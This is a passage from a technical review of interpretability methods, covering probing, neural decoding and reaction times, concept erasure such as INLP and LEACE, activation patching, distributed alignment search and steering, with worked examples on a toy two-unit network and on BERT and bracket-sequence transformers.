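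The researchers also trained a new probe on the error words instead of testing the existing one on them. The 74.7% therefore shows that some code for number was present, but not that it was the code the network uses when it succeeds. Training a probe on the correct words and testing it on the errors would have checked whether the code was the same. The probe had two hidden layers and the network's readout had only one, so the probe may have extracted information that the readout could not.

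Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that, for the connection to the closest verb, the drop in probe accuracy on the model's errors "may imply a causal relation" between identifying the connection and choosing the suffix. The drop is 14 points with a linear probe but only about 6 with a more expressive one.

The two groups also contain different mixes of examples. The network restored *-ak* more often when the closest verb was connected to the word than when it was not (80.5% against 70.2%). By the paper's counts for *-ak* in sentences with *da*, a probe that always answered "connected" would score about 76% on the network's successes and 65% on its errors without reading the hidden state. Reporting the AUROC within each group would remove this effect. The drop in number decoding that Giulianelli and colleagues found on wrong verbs is also only correlational, which is why their later edit to the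 activations matters.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on a large language model's activations to predict whether its answer was correct. They then sampled many answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. The probe could often pick out a correct answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one, which suggests that the activations carry information about correctness that does not determine which answer the model usually gives. However, the probe learned from answers labelled as right or wrong, and the model does not have these labels when it answers. Such probes also transferred poorly between datasets, so their success may partly reflect cues specific to one dataset.

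### Distance from the decoder's boundary

An error split uses only whether the decoder and the system were right. The distance-to-boundary test also uses how strongly the activity favours one answer. For a linear decoder with weights w and offset b, the signed distance of an activation vector h from the boundary is

(w · h + b) / |w|.

*Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* (Ritchie and Carlson, 2016) derives the test from signal detection theory, a model of how an observer decides between two possibilities from noisy evidence. The farther the evidence is from the boundary between the two possibilities, the more strongly it favours one of them. With h1 from the original two-unit network, for example, the log-odds that z is +1 are 8h1, so an activation of 0.1 gives odds of about 2 to 1 and an activation of 0.5 gives odds of about 55 to 1. People tend to decide faster when the evidence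 is stronger, so if they rely on the activity that the decoder reads, they should respond faster to examples farther from its boundary.

Ritchie and Carlson review two experiments in which people judged whether pictures showed something animate. The first used brain scans of responses to 92 images. In the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, people responded faster to images farther from the decoder's boundary. The second used magnetic recordings of responses to 24 images, with a separate decoder every 20 milliseconds. The correlation between distance and reaction time rose and fell with decoding accuracy, which Ritchie and Carlson present as the predicted result. But *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (2015), the original report, shows that the prediction held only after the researchers analysed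 animate and inanimate images separately. In both experiments, the correlation came mostly from the animate images.

Animate and inanimate objects also tend to differ in shape. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, controlled for this with 32 pictures of pets, insects, tools and vegetables, including elongated and rounded objects in both the animate and inanimate groups. They combined reaction time and accuracy into a single measure of performance (lower is better). In the LOC, this measure's correlation with distance was −0.58 for animate objects and −0.12 for inanimate ones, and the inanimate correlation was not quite significant. A decoder that captured the evidence behind the decision should have predicted responses to both kinds of object.

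In the early visual cortex, the correlation for animate objects was small but significant (−0.13), even though animacy was not decodable there. The distance must therefore have reflected some other property of the images that also affected performance. Such a property could also contribute to the correlation in the LOC.

Differences in difficulty between inputs can produce this kind of correlation with an unused signal. In the second version of the two-unit network, half the inputs give a weak signal. Among inputs with z = +1, the correlation between h1 and the unused h2 is 0.36, although their noise is independent. It would be zero if every input had the same signal strength. If a researcher presents each input 16 times and averages the activity, the correlation rises to 0.90, because averaging removes most of the noise but not the differences in difficulty.

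In the experiment with 92 images, the brain scans and the reaction times came from different people. Random variation in one person's brain could not have affected another person's response, so the correlation must come from differences between the images. An image that is hard to recognise could both produce a weaker pattern in the inferior temporal cortex and slow the response, even if the response does not depend on that pattern.

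Researchers can run the same test on an artificial network by replacing reaction time with the confidence of the network's output, such as the difference in score between the two most likely answers. They can also record every unit and keep the input's difficulty constant, which is harder with a brain. But a unit that doesn't influence the output will still agree with it if both receive the same error from an earlier layer.

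### Does decoding show representation?

Ritchie and colleagues direct their philosophical argument at what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if information is decodable from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They reconstruct the case for it in four steps:

1. Decoding shows that activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
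2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the system can use.
4. A neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so information that a linear decoder can extract is in a form the brain can use.

The authors reject the inference from the fourth step. Even if the brain reads its own signals by combining them linearly, it may not use the combination that the decoder found. A linear decoder will use any difference between the conditions. For instance, a decoder can identify the orientation of a striped pattern from scans of the primary visual cortex, although each measurement covers an area at least as wide as the columns of neurons that encode orientation. Researchers disagree about whether the decoder relies on uneven sampling of those columns, on larger-scale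 biases across the cortex or on responses to the edges of the image. So even in a region known to represent orientation, successful decoding does not show that the decoder relies on the signals the brain uses to represent it.

A high decoding score is a reason to investigate further whether the information is used, but it doesn't support more than that. A defender of the dictum could argue that decodability is evidence of use, though not proof. The brain has limited resources, and training shapes a network's activations to serve a task, so information that is unusually easy to decode probably has some function. This is the strongest defence, but *Probing the Probing Paradigm* found that networks also make information accessible as a by-product.

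Ritchie and colleagues agree that predicting behaviour strengthens the case for use, but argue that a region may carry information that correlates with the information guiding behaviour without being the source of that information. For instance, activity in the primary visual cortex can predict whether someone experiences a visual illusion because early processing affects the later processing that determines the response.

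They propose using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity, as in the distance-to-boundary test. They argue that if the distances predict reaction times, it is implausible that the information is present but in the wrong format. They add that the existing results are not enough to draw conclusions about representation. The two-unit example is another reason for caution, because the network does not use h2 even though h2 has the right format and its distance from the boundary predicts the output's confidence.

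De-Wit and colleagues argue that a decoder shows what an experimenter can learn from neural activity, whereas a claim about use concerns what the rest of the brain can extract from it. They cite the patient DF, who was severely impaired at judging where objects were in relation to one another, even though researchers could reconstruct the normal map of visual space in DF's primary visual cortex. An outside observer could therefore read positions from the map that DF could not report.

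They therefore recommend asking which aspect of the activity in one area affects the next. The motor cortex is unlikely to receive signals directly from the primary visual cortex, so a correlation with a button press leaves out the steps in between. They recommend testing whether a decoder's output in one visual area predicts later activity in another. This test follows the signal more closely, but both areas could still be responding to a common source. They describe a study that went further, in which van Kerkoerle and colleagues stimulated the primary visual cortex at a high frequency and observed increased activity in a later area, V4.

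Despite these objections, researchers can still use a decoder only to predict behaviour. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), quoted in Discover's *fMRI More Voxels More Problems*, object to the claim that a brain region represents some information, but accept the claim that its activity can predict behaviour. Similarly, a probe that reliably predicts a language model's errors could flag doubtful answers even if the model does not use the information the probe decodes.

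### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for showing that part of a language model represents a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe with suitable controls can provide evidence for the information criterion, but the use criterion requires an intervention, as the two-unit network shows.

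Researchers can look for misrepresentation in a model's errors. If a probe decodes "plural" from the model's activations after a singular subject, and the model then produces a plural verb, the activations may have misrepresented the subject. But the probe's output and the verb could also both reflect a mistake made elsewhere. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the activations from singular to plural on sentences the model normally gets right, and check whether it then produces plural verbs.

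## Removing the decoded information and watching the output

Erasing a variable from a network's activations directly tests whether the network uses it. Researchers edit the activations so that a decoder can no longer recover the variable, run the rest of the network, and measure the effect on the output. If the network depends on the information at that point, the output should get worse in the way expected for that variable. The result is meaningful only if the edit removed the information and little else, and both conditions are hard to meet.

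### Removing one direction

The simplest edit removes the direction that a linear probe has learned. If the probe has weights w, and ŵ is w scaled to length one, each activation vector h becomes

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ.

This projection subtracts the part of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. The old probe then gives every input the same score.

In the two-unit network from the first section, h1 and h2 both carry z, and the output is the sign of h1. The best probe weights the units equally, so its direction is (1, 1). Removing that direction replaces h1 with (h1 − h2)/2, where the two copies of z cancel and only noise remains.

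| Removed | Accuracy of the output | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| direction (1, 1) | 50% | 50% |
| unit h2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| unit h1 | 50% | 97.7% |

Removing (1, 1) correctly shows that the network's output depends on z. However, half of that direction's weight is on h2, which the network never uses, so removing h2 alone doesn't change the output. A direction can therefore be necessary even if the network uses a different one. The edit also makes the output depend on h2, which it didn't before, because the new value of h1 depends on h2.

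In the last row of the table, the output fails although a new probe can still decode z from h2. *Refit the Probe* found this pattern in small sequence models that track the nesting depth of brackets. Removing the probe's direction reduced these models' accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe did as well as the original. Across all the tasks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. The paper argues that when a new probe still succeeds, the size of the drop in the output doesn't show whether the model needed the variable. This is right for small drops, because the model may be reading another copy. It seems too strong for large drops, because the failure in the last row correctly identifies h1 as the copy the network uses, even though z can still be decoded from h2.

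### Iterative nullspace projection

Removing one direction often leaves the variable decodable because a classifier's weights may not point along the line between the class means. If the noise in h2 doubles, for example, the best probe gives h1 four times as much weight as h2, although the class means still differ equally in both units. Removing the direction (4, 1) leaves part of that difference, and a new probe decodes z with 77% accuracy. The edit also reverses the sign of the signal in h1, so the output is right only 23% of the time.

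Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of all the directions that have no effect on its scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
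5. Combine all the removals into a single projection.

INLP was tested on word vectors for the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men and the 7,500 most strongly associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy was only 49.3% after 35 rounds. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which means that much of the gender information remained in a nonlinear form.

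INLP can also remove far more than it needs to. In the two-unit network with extra noise, a second round would remove the only remaining direction and leave no activity.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear decoder can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector. A linear decoder's average score for a class depends only on the class mean, so if the means are equal, every class gets the same average score. For a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing varying scores with their average never increases the expected loss. The best constant guess is therefore at least as good as any linear decoder.

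The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. Let δ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a variable with two values and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE uses the weights w of a least-squares linear predictor to estimate how far an activation vector lies towards one class, then subtracts that amount along the line between the class means. INLP instead subtracts along its classifier's weights, so it can leave a difference between the means.

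Mean projection instead removes δ itself by orthogonal projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one step of mean projection removes the information about as well as many steps of INLP and disturbs the rest of the space less. In the two-unit network with extra noise, LEACE and mean projection both reduce the output to exactly 50%.

The guarantee does not cover every way of evaluating a linear decoder. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. For example, suppose a linear score is +1 for 90% of positive examples, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for all negative examples. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

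The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be undecodable when all professions are pooled but still decodable among nurses.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. They removed six properties from the final layer, one at a time: grammatical relations between words (dependency labels), fine and coarse parts of speech, types of named entity, and the beginnings and ends of phrases.

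They used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any edit of that size would do. The second, which they call selectivity, gives the model the correct labels again and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After restoring labels |
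|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Before any information was removed, the model predicted words with about 94% accuracy because it could see the word it had to predict. With the word masked, accuracy started at about 57% and the results were broadly similar, except for dependency labels. Accuracy fell to 4.67% both after removing dependency-label information and after removing random directions, so that comparison cannot show whether the model uses the label information.

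The random control changes which property appears most important. Removing dependency labels caused the largest drop, but deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors did almost as much damage. Fine parts of speech have the largest gap between targeted and random removal, at 44 points.

The errors were also consistent with losing part-of-speech information. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on masked conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on masked nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. The model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". It predicted a noun or verb in place of 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal.

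Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction after removing that property (p = 0.87). The rank correlation, recalculated from their table, is −0.09. However, the drop was always larger for properties that had more directions removed. Subtracting the drop caused by removing random directions raises the correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.6. With only six properties, neither correlation is significantly different from zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about how probe accuracy relates to the drop in general.

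Phrase boundaries are a clearer example. Probes decoded them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing them from the final layer did not hurt the model's performance. The model may still have used them in earlier layers. When the researchers removed them from intermediate layers, with the word masked, the effects were largest at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends.

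In Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy's *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, networks encoded a property that their training task did not need. These networks would be a good negative control for erasure. If task performance dropped sharply after the property was removed, that would suggest that the edit itself, rather than the loss of the property, had caused the drop.

### Gentler erasure

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE removed between 12 and 45. Each cell in the table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

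| Property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property for two of the three properties. With LEACE and mean projection, removing the property always did more damage, and random removal had almost no effect. These results support the claim that the model uses all three properties, but they also show that most of INLP's original effect came from damage to other information. For example, the drop for dependency labels was 85 points with INLP but 7 with LEACE.

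The re-test also shows that INLP can be unstable. For fine parts of speech, it removed 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original study, and accuracy after random removal was 4.9%, compared with 56.5% originally. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the differences largely to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. They report single runs on one model but say repeated runs gave similar results.

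Removing many directions can still be informative if removing the same number at random does little harm. *Refit the Probe* measured the drop as a share of the model's accuracy above chance. On the parity and reordering tasks, removing a single direction lowered this accuracy by at most 4.9%. INLP lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 3.9% for random removal. On the bracket task, removing 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions with INLP lowered it by 93%, but removing 100 at random lowered it by 59%. Removing 32 directions gave a much clearer comparison, with drops of 83% for INLP and 4% for random removal.

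*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE with a stricter control, a random edit that removes a similar amount of activity. Without this matching, a random direction may carry very little activity, which makes removing it look harmless. Erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT reduced accuracy on a language task from 59% to 45.7%.

Random controls cannot detect damage to a property that is correlated with the target. If formal sentences in the data are usually plural, equalising the means for singular and plural also removes some information about formality. Restoring the correct labels may not reveal this damage either, because the retrained output layer can use the labels as a substitute for the correlated property. To detect it, researchers need data in which the two properties vary independently, just as they do to test a probe for shared confounds.

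### When the output does not change

A network may have used the erased information even if its output stays the same. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested erasure on a task where they knew which information mattered. The models decided whether one sentence implies another that differs by a noun phrase. For example, "I bought a dog" implies "I bought an animal", but "I did not buy a dog" does not imply "I did not buy an animal". The correct answer depends only on the relation between the two noun phrases and on whether the context reverses the direction of inference.

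Removing both features together with INLP barely changed the accuracy of the best models. Removing the correct answer itself from one RoBERTa model lowered a probe's accuracy for the answer from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. Another version of the model lost 16.5 points of accuracy.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few directions from a redundant representation. They also assume that the model's final classifier is linear, but that cannot be right if the new probe was well trained, because a linear classifier that gets 78.2% of the edited examples right would itself be a linear probe with that accuracy. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it may have used information that the linear probe missed.

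In the same study, keeping as few as three random directions could either preserve the model's full accuracy or destroy it, so a single random baseline can be misleading. The researchers also tested keeping only the directions found by INLP. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the correct answer, or for the two features combined, which suggests that these directions carry information the classifier can use.

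Stopping INLP too early also leaves information behind. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe predicted whether a Llama model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.94, and 32 rounds of INLP reduced this only to 0.73. RLACE, which looks for the removal that most hinders a linear classifier, reduced it to 0.48. The removed direction, which the paper calls "necessary", is necessary for the probe to detect correctness, but the result does not show that the model's answers depend on it.

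Weakening a signal does not erase it. If an edit shrinks the activity along one direction to a tenth of its size, a new linear probe can multiply its weight on that direction by ten, so the information is still fully available to it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) explains this for a more general family of edits. The network's existing readout, however, may no longer respond to the information properly.

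Removing nonlinear information remains difficult. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) checks whether any information remains by training new classifiers on the edited activations. This can detect remaining information, but testing a limited set of classifiers can't prove that none remains. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier work in which protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier did not protect against another.

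Later layers can also recover the removed information. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points when the words were visible. A likely explanation is that the model recomputed the part of speech from the word itself. *LEACE* therefore proposes *concept scrubbing*, which erases the variable at every layer in turn.

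A network may also have a backup pathway. Suppose the two-unit network outputs the sign of h1 but switches to h2 whenever h1 is zero. Setting h1 to zero leaves accuracy at 97.7%, although the network had been using h1 on every input. About 4% of the answers change, because the noise sometimes gives the units opposite signs, so comparing answers input by input would reveal an effect that does not show up in average accuracy. Removing the direction (1, 1) removes the signal from both units and still brings accuracy down to 50%.

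*Refit the Probe* reports one run in which erasure appeared complete but had no effect on the model's performance. After INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer of a small Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer), a new probe scored 51.4% on parity, close to chance, but the model still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, no later layer could have provided a backup pathway. The answer may have remained in a nonlinear form, such as the length of the activation vector, which a final normalisation step could make readable by the output layer.

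### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measures for both kinds of error. They edited BERT's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". *Completeness* measures how fully an edit changes the target property. *Selectivity* measures how well it preserves other properties, in this case whether the noun closest to the verb is singular or plural.

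Both measures use validation probes, which the researchers trained on separate data where the two nouns' numbers were independent. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability p after the edit, the completeness of removing this two-valued property is

c = 1 − 2 |p − ½|.

Completeness is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when it is certain. For an edit that tries to switch the property to its opposite value, completeness is the probability that the probe gives the new value. For the other noun, if the probability of "plural" changes from q to q′, selectivity is

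s = 1 − |q′ − q| / m,

where m is the largest change possible from q. The researchers average both measures over the test examples. They combine the averages C and S into a score called *reliability*, equal to 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. The table shows the most reliable setting of each method at BERT's final layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
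|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear switch to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods had the lowest reliability at nearly every layer. The study did not include LEACE.

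Canby and colleagues conclude that removing information may be a poor way to test whether a network uses it. However, their measure of completeness does not directly test whether the information remains. A score of 0.33 means that the validation probe assigns one of the two answers an average probability of about 83%, but that answer could be unrelated to the subject. If the probe assigned 90% probability to "plural" for every edited example, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the probe's answers carried no information. A newly trained probe would distinguish this case from one in which information remains.

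Canby and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their validation probes were not trained on edited activations, and removal may produce activations unlike any that a real sentence would. In their example, changing "boy" to "boys" naturally makes the sentence's subject plural, but no English noun would leave the subject without grammatical number. Worse output after removal may therefore partly reflect the network's response to unfamiliar activations.

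## Replacing or steering the decoded information

Researchers can change the value of a variable, for example from singular to plural, instead of removing the information about it. The prediction is then more specific, because the output should change to a particular answer and not just get worse. An interchange intervention changes the value by copying activity from another input, and steering changes it by adding a chosen vector.

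### Copying activity from another input

The basic operation is activation patching, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates with landmarks. The researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, such as a layer's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

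An interchange intervention combines this operation with a hypothesis about what the copied activity represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) states the hypothesis as a simple algorithm with intermediate variables. In the paper's main task, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm computes one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair matches, then compares the two. Testing the left-pair variable takes six steps.

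1. Choose a base input, such as (A, A, B, B). Both pairs match, so the correct answer is "true".
2. Choose a source input, such as (A, B, C, D). Neither pair matches, so the correct answer is again "true".
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer if its left-pair variable came from the source and everything else from the base. The left pair now counts as different and the right pair still matches, so the answer is "false".
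4. Run the network on the source and store the part of its activity that supposedly carries the left-pair result.
5. Run the network on the base, replace that part with the stored activity, and let the remaining layers continue.
6. Check whether the network answers "false".

In this example, the predicted answer differs from the correct answers to both inputs, so the network cannot produce it by answering either input correctly. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or interchange accuracy for short, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that testing every possible pair is usually impractical, so researchers estimate the accuracy from random samples.

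The two-unit network outputs the sign of h1. When the base has z = −1 and the source has z = +1, copying h1 from the source makes the output positive 97.7% of the time. Copying h2 instead does not change the output, which is positive only 2.3% of the time. This test therefore distinguishes the two units, whereas any score based on activations and labels alone does not.

### Learning which part to swap

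A swap can fail because the researcher chose the wrong part of the activity. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and its output is "true" if the two hidden units add up to more than 1.8. Copying the value of x₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". The hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying only the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the activity back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate equal to one input. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

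Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy. The procedure rotates the base and source activity, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's output match the algorithm's prediction more often. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a single direction v of length one, the swap is

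h′ = h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] v.

The swap does not change the remaining coordinates. These include what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the behavioural null-space, activity that does not affect the network's behaviour, such as h2 in the two-unit network. A later version of the method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

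Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network with three layers of 16 units that had learned to compare pairs. Chance is about 50%.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| which object comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

A search for groups of individual units instead gave a best interchange accuracy of only 60% for the first algorithm in layer 1. The network thus appears to compute both comparisons early and store them in combinations of units. These accuracies are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used for the search, so they may be somewhat too high.

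Even perfect interchange accuracy may not show what form a representation takes. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ by one word. Swapping 256 dimensions at layer 9 changed the model's answers exactly as if the relation between the two words (for example, whether "dog" implies "mammal") had changed. But a second search within those dimensions found a way to swap the identity of a word with up to 98% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the model stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. A later layer could then compute the relation.

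### Steering in the two-unit network

Steering adds a vector to the activations without consulting a source input. If v has length one, the edit is

h′ = h + s v,

where s is the size of the push. To make the two-unit network treat an input with z = −1 as if z were +1, the push has to move the mean of h1 from −1 to +1. A push along a direction at an angle θ to h1 changes h1 by s cos θ, so it must have size 2 / cos θ.

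| Direction of the push | Angle to h1 | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0° | 2 |
| best probe, (1, 1) | 45° | 2.83 |
| mostly h2 | 80° | 11.5 |
| h2 | 90° | no size works |

Pushing along the probe's direction therefore steers the network, although the network uses only h1 and half of the direction's squared length lies along h2. Almost any direction would work with a large enough push. Successful steering shows that the direction overlaps with something the network uses, but not that the network uses that exact direction.

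Comparing the probe with random directions of the same length does not solve this. In 768 dimensions, a typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction, so it would need a push of about 55 to have the same effect. A probe at 45 degrees to the direction the network uses would therefore have a much larger effect than random directions. It is more informative to compare the probe with the direction that changes the output most per unit of length, which the researcher can estimate from the gradient.

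Steering can also push activity outside its normal range. If an input already has z = +1, a push of 2.83 along the probe's direction moves both units from about 1 to about 3, which is four standard deviations above their usual mean. An interchange intervention from a source with z = +1 would leave them near 1, because it replaces their values instead of adding to them. The push of 11.5 raises h2 from −1 to about 10. That has no effect here because nothing depends on h2, but in a larger network such values could trigger computations that no ordinary input triggers.

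Swapping can also produce activity that is unusual for the network. Copying h1 alone from a source with z = +1 into a base with z = −1 gives activity near (1, −1). Each value is normal by itself, but the two units rarely differ this much. Steering the same base along (1, 1) by exactly 2.83 would produce the normal pair (1, 1). With either method, the edited activity as a whole should resemble activity that the network produces on real inputs.

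### Which variables a bracket-matching transformer uses

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared probes with interventions on a task whose relevant variables are known exactly. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets. Every closing bracket has to match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which the researchers call the top of the stack. They studied three variables:

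- *depth*, the number of brackets currently open, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the sequence ([{}]);
- *distance*, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting;
- *top of the stack*, the bracket that has to be closed next.

In the main model, with 20 types of bracket and 64-dimensional activations, a probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The probes for depth and distance were weaker, with correlations between predicted and true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Both correlations fell to 0.18 on sequences longer than those the probes were trained on.

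The researchers then removed the directions that the depth and distance probes used. For the top of the stack, they blocked the second layer's attention from the current position to the matching open bracket. They measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. This accuracy was close to 100% before any intervention.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Change in random control |
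|---|---|---|
| remove depth direction | 0 points | not given |
| remove 2 distance directions | 0 points | −19.7 points |
| remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| remove 32 distance directions | −45.8 points | −75.1 points |
| block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 points | −1.4 points |

The depth and attention results come from four models trained on harder versions of the task, while the distance results come from the main model. Depth was easier to decode in those four models, with a probe explaining 71% to 89% of its variance, but removing it still had no effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that all three variables are decodable, but that the model's predictions depend on attention to the top of the stack and not on the decoded depth and distance directions.

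The attention result is convincing because blocking one connection destroys the model's performance, while blocking a random one has little effect. The negative results for depth and distance are less convincing. The researchers also removed the probe's direction for the top of the stack from the residual stream, which had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Yet the model needs the top of the stack to choose which bracket to close, and in this architecture that information can reach the readout only through the residual stream. If removing a probe's direction can miss a variable that the model must be using, the lack of an effect for depth and distance is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

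Another reason for caution is that the probes read the output of the second and last layer, after the attention has already found the matching bracket. Removing a direction there can show whether the readout depends on it, but not whether the attention did. When the researchers instead removed the probes' directions from the vectors the second layer uses to compute attention, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from a normal value of about 0.98. They infer that the attention mechanism probably does use the decoded geometry. However, they removed 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions and did not compare this with removing the same number of random dimensions, so some of the drop may be general damage.

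Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching to find where the model retrieves the bracket's type. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing one, then restored the original activations at the closing position. Restoring them before the second layer's attention did not help, which shows that the closing position had not yet received the bracket's type. Restoring them afterwards always corrected the answer, but as they note, this was guaranteed because no later step brings in information from other positions.

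The same architecture behaved similarly when trained on artificial sentences with subject–verb agreement. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, reducing accuracy to chance required blocking this attention in both layers, so testing the second layer alone would have understated how much the model depends on access to the subject.

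### Splitting a truth probe into features

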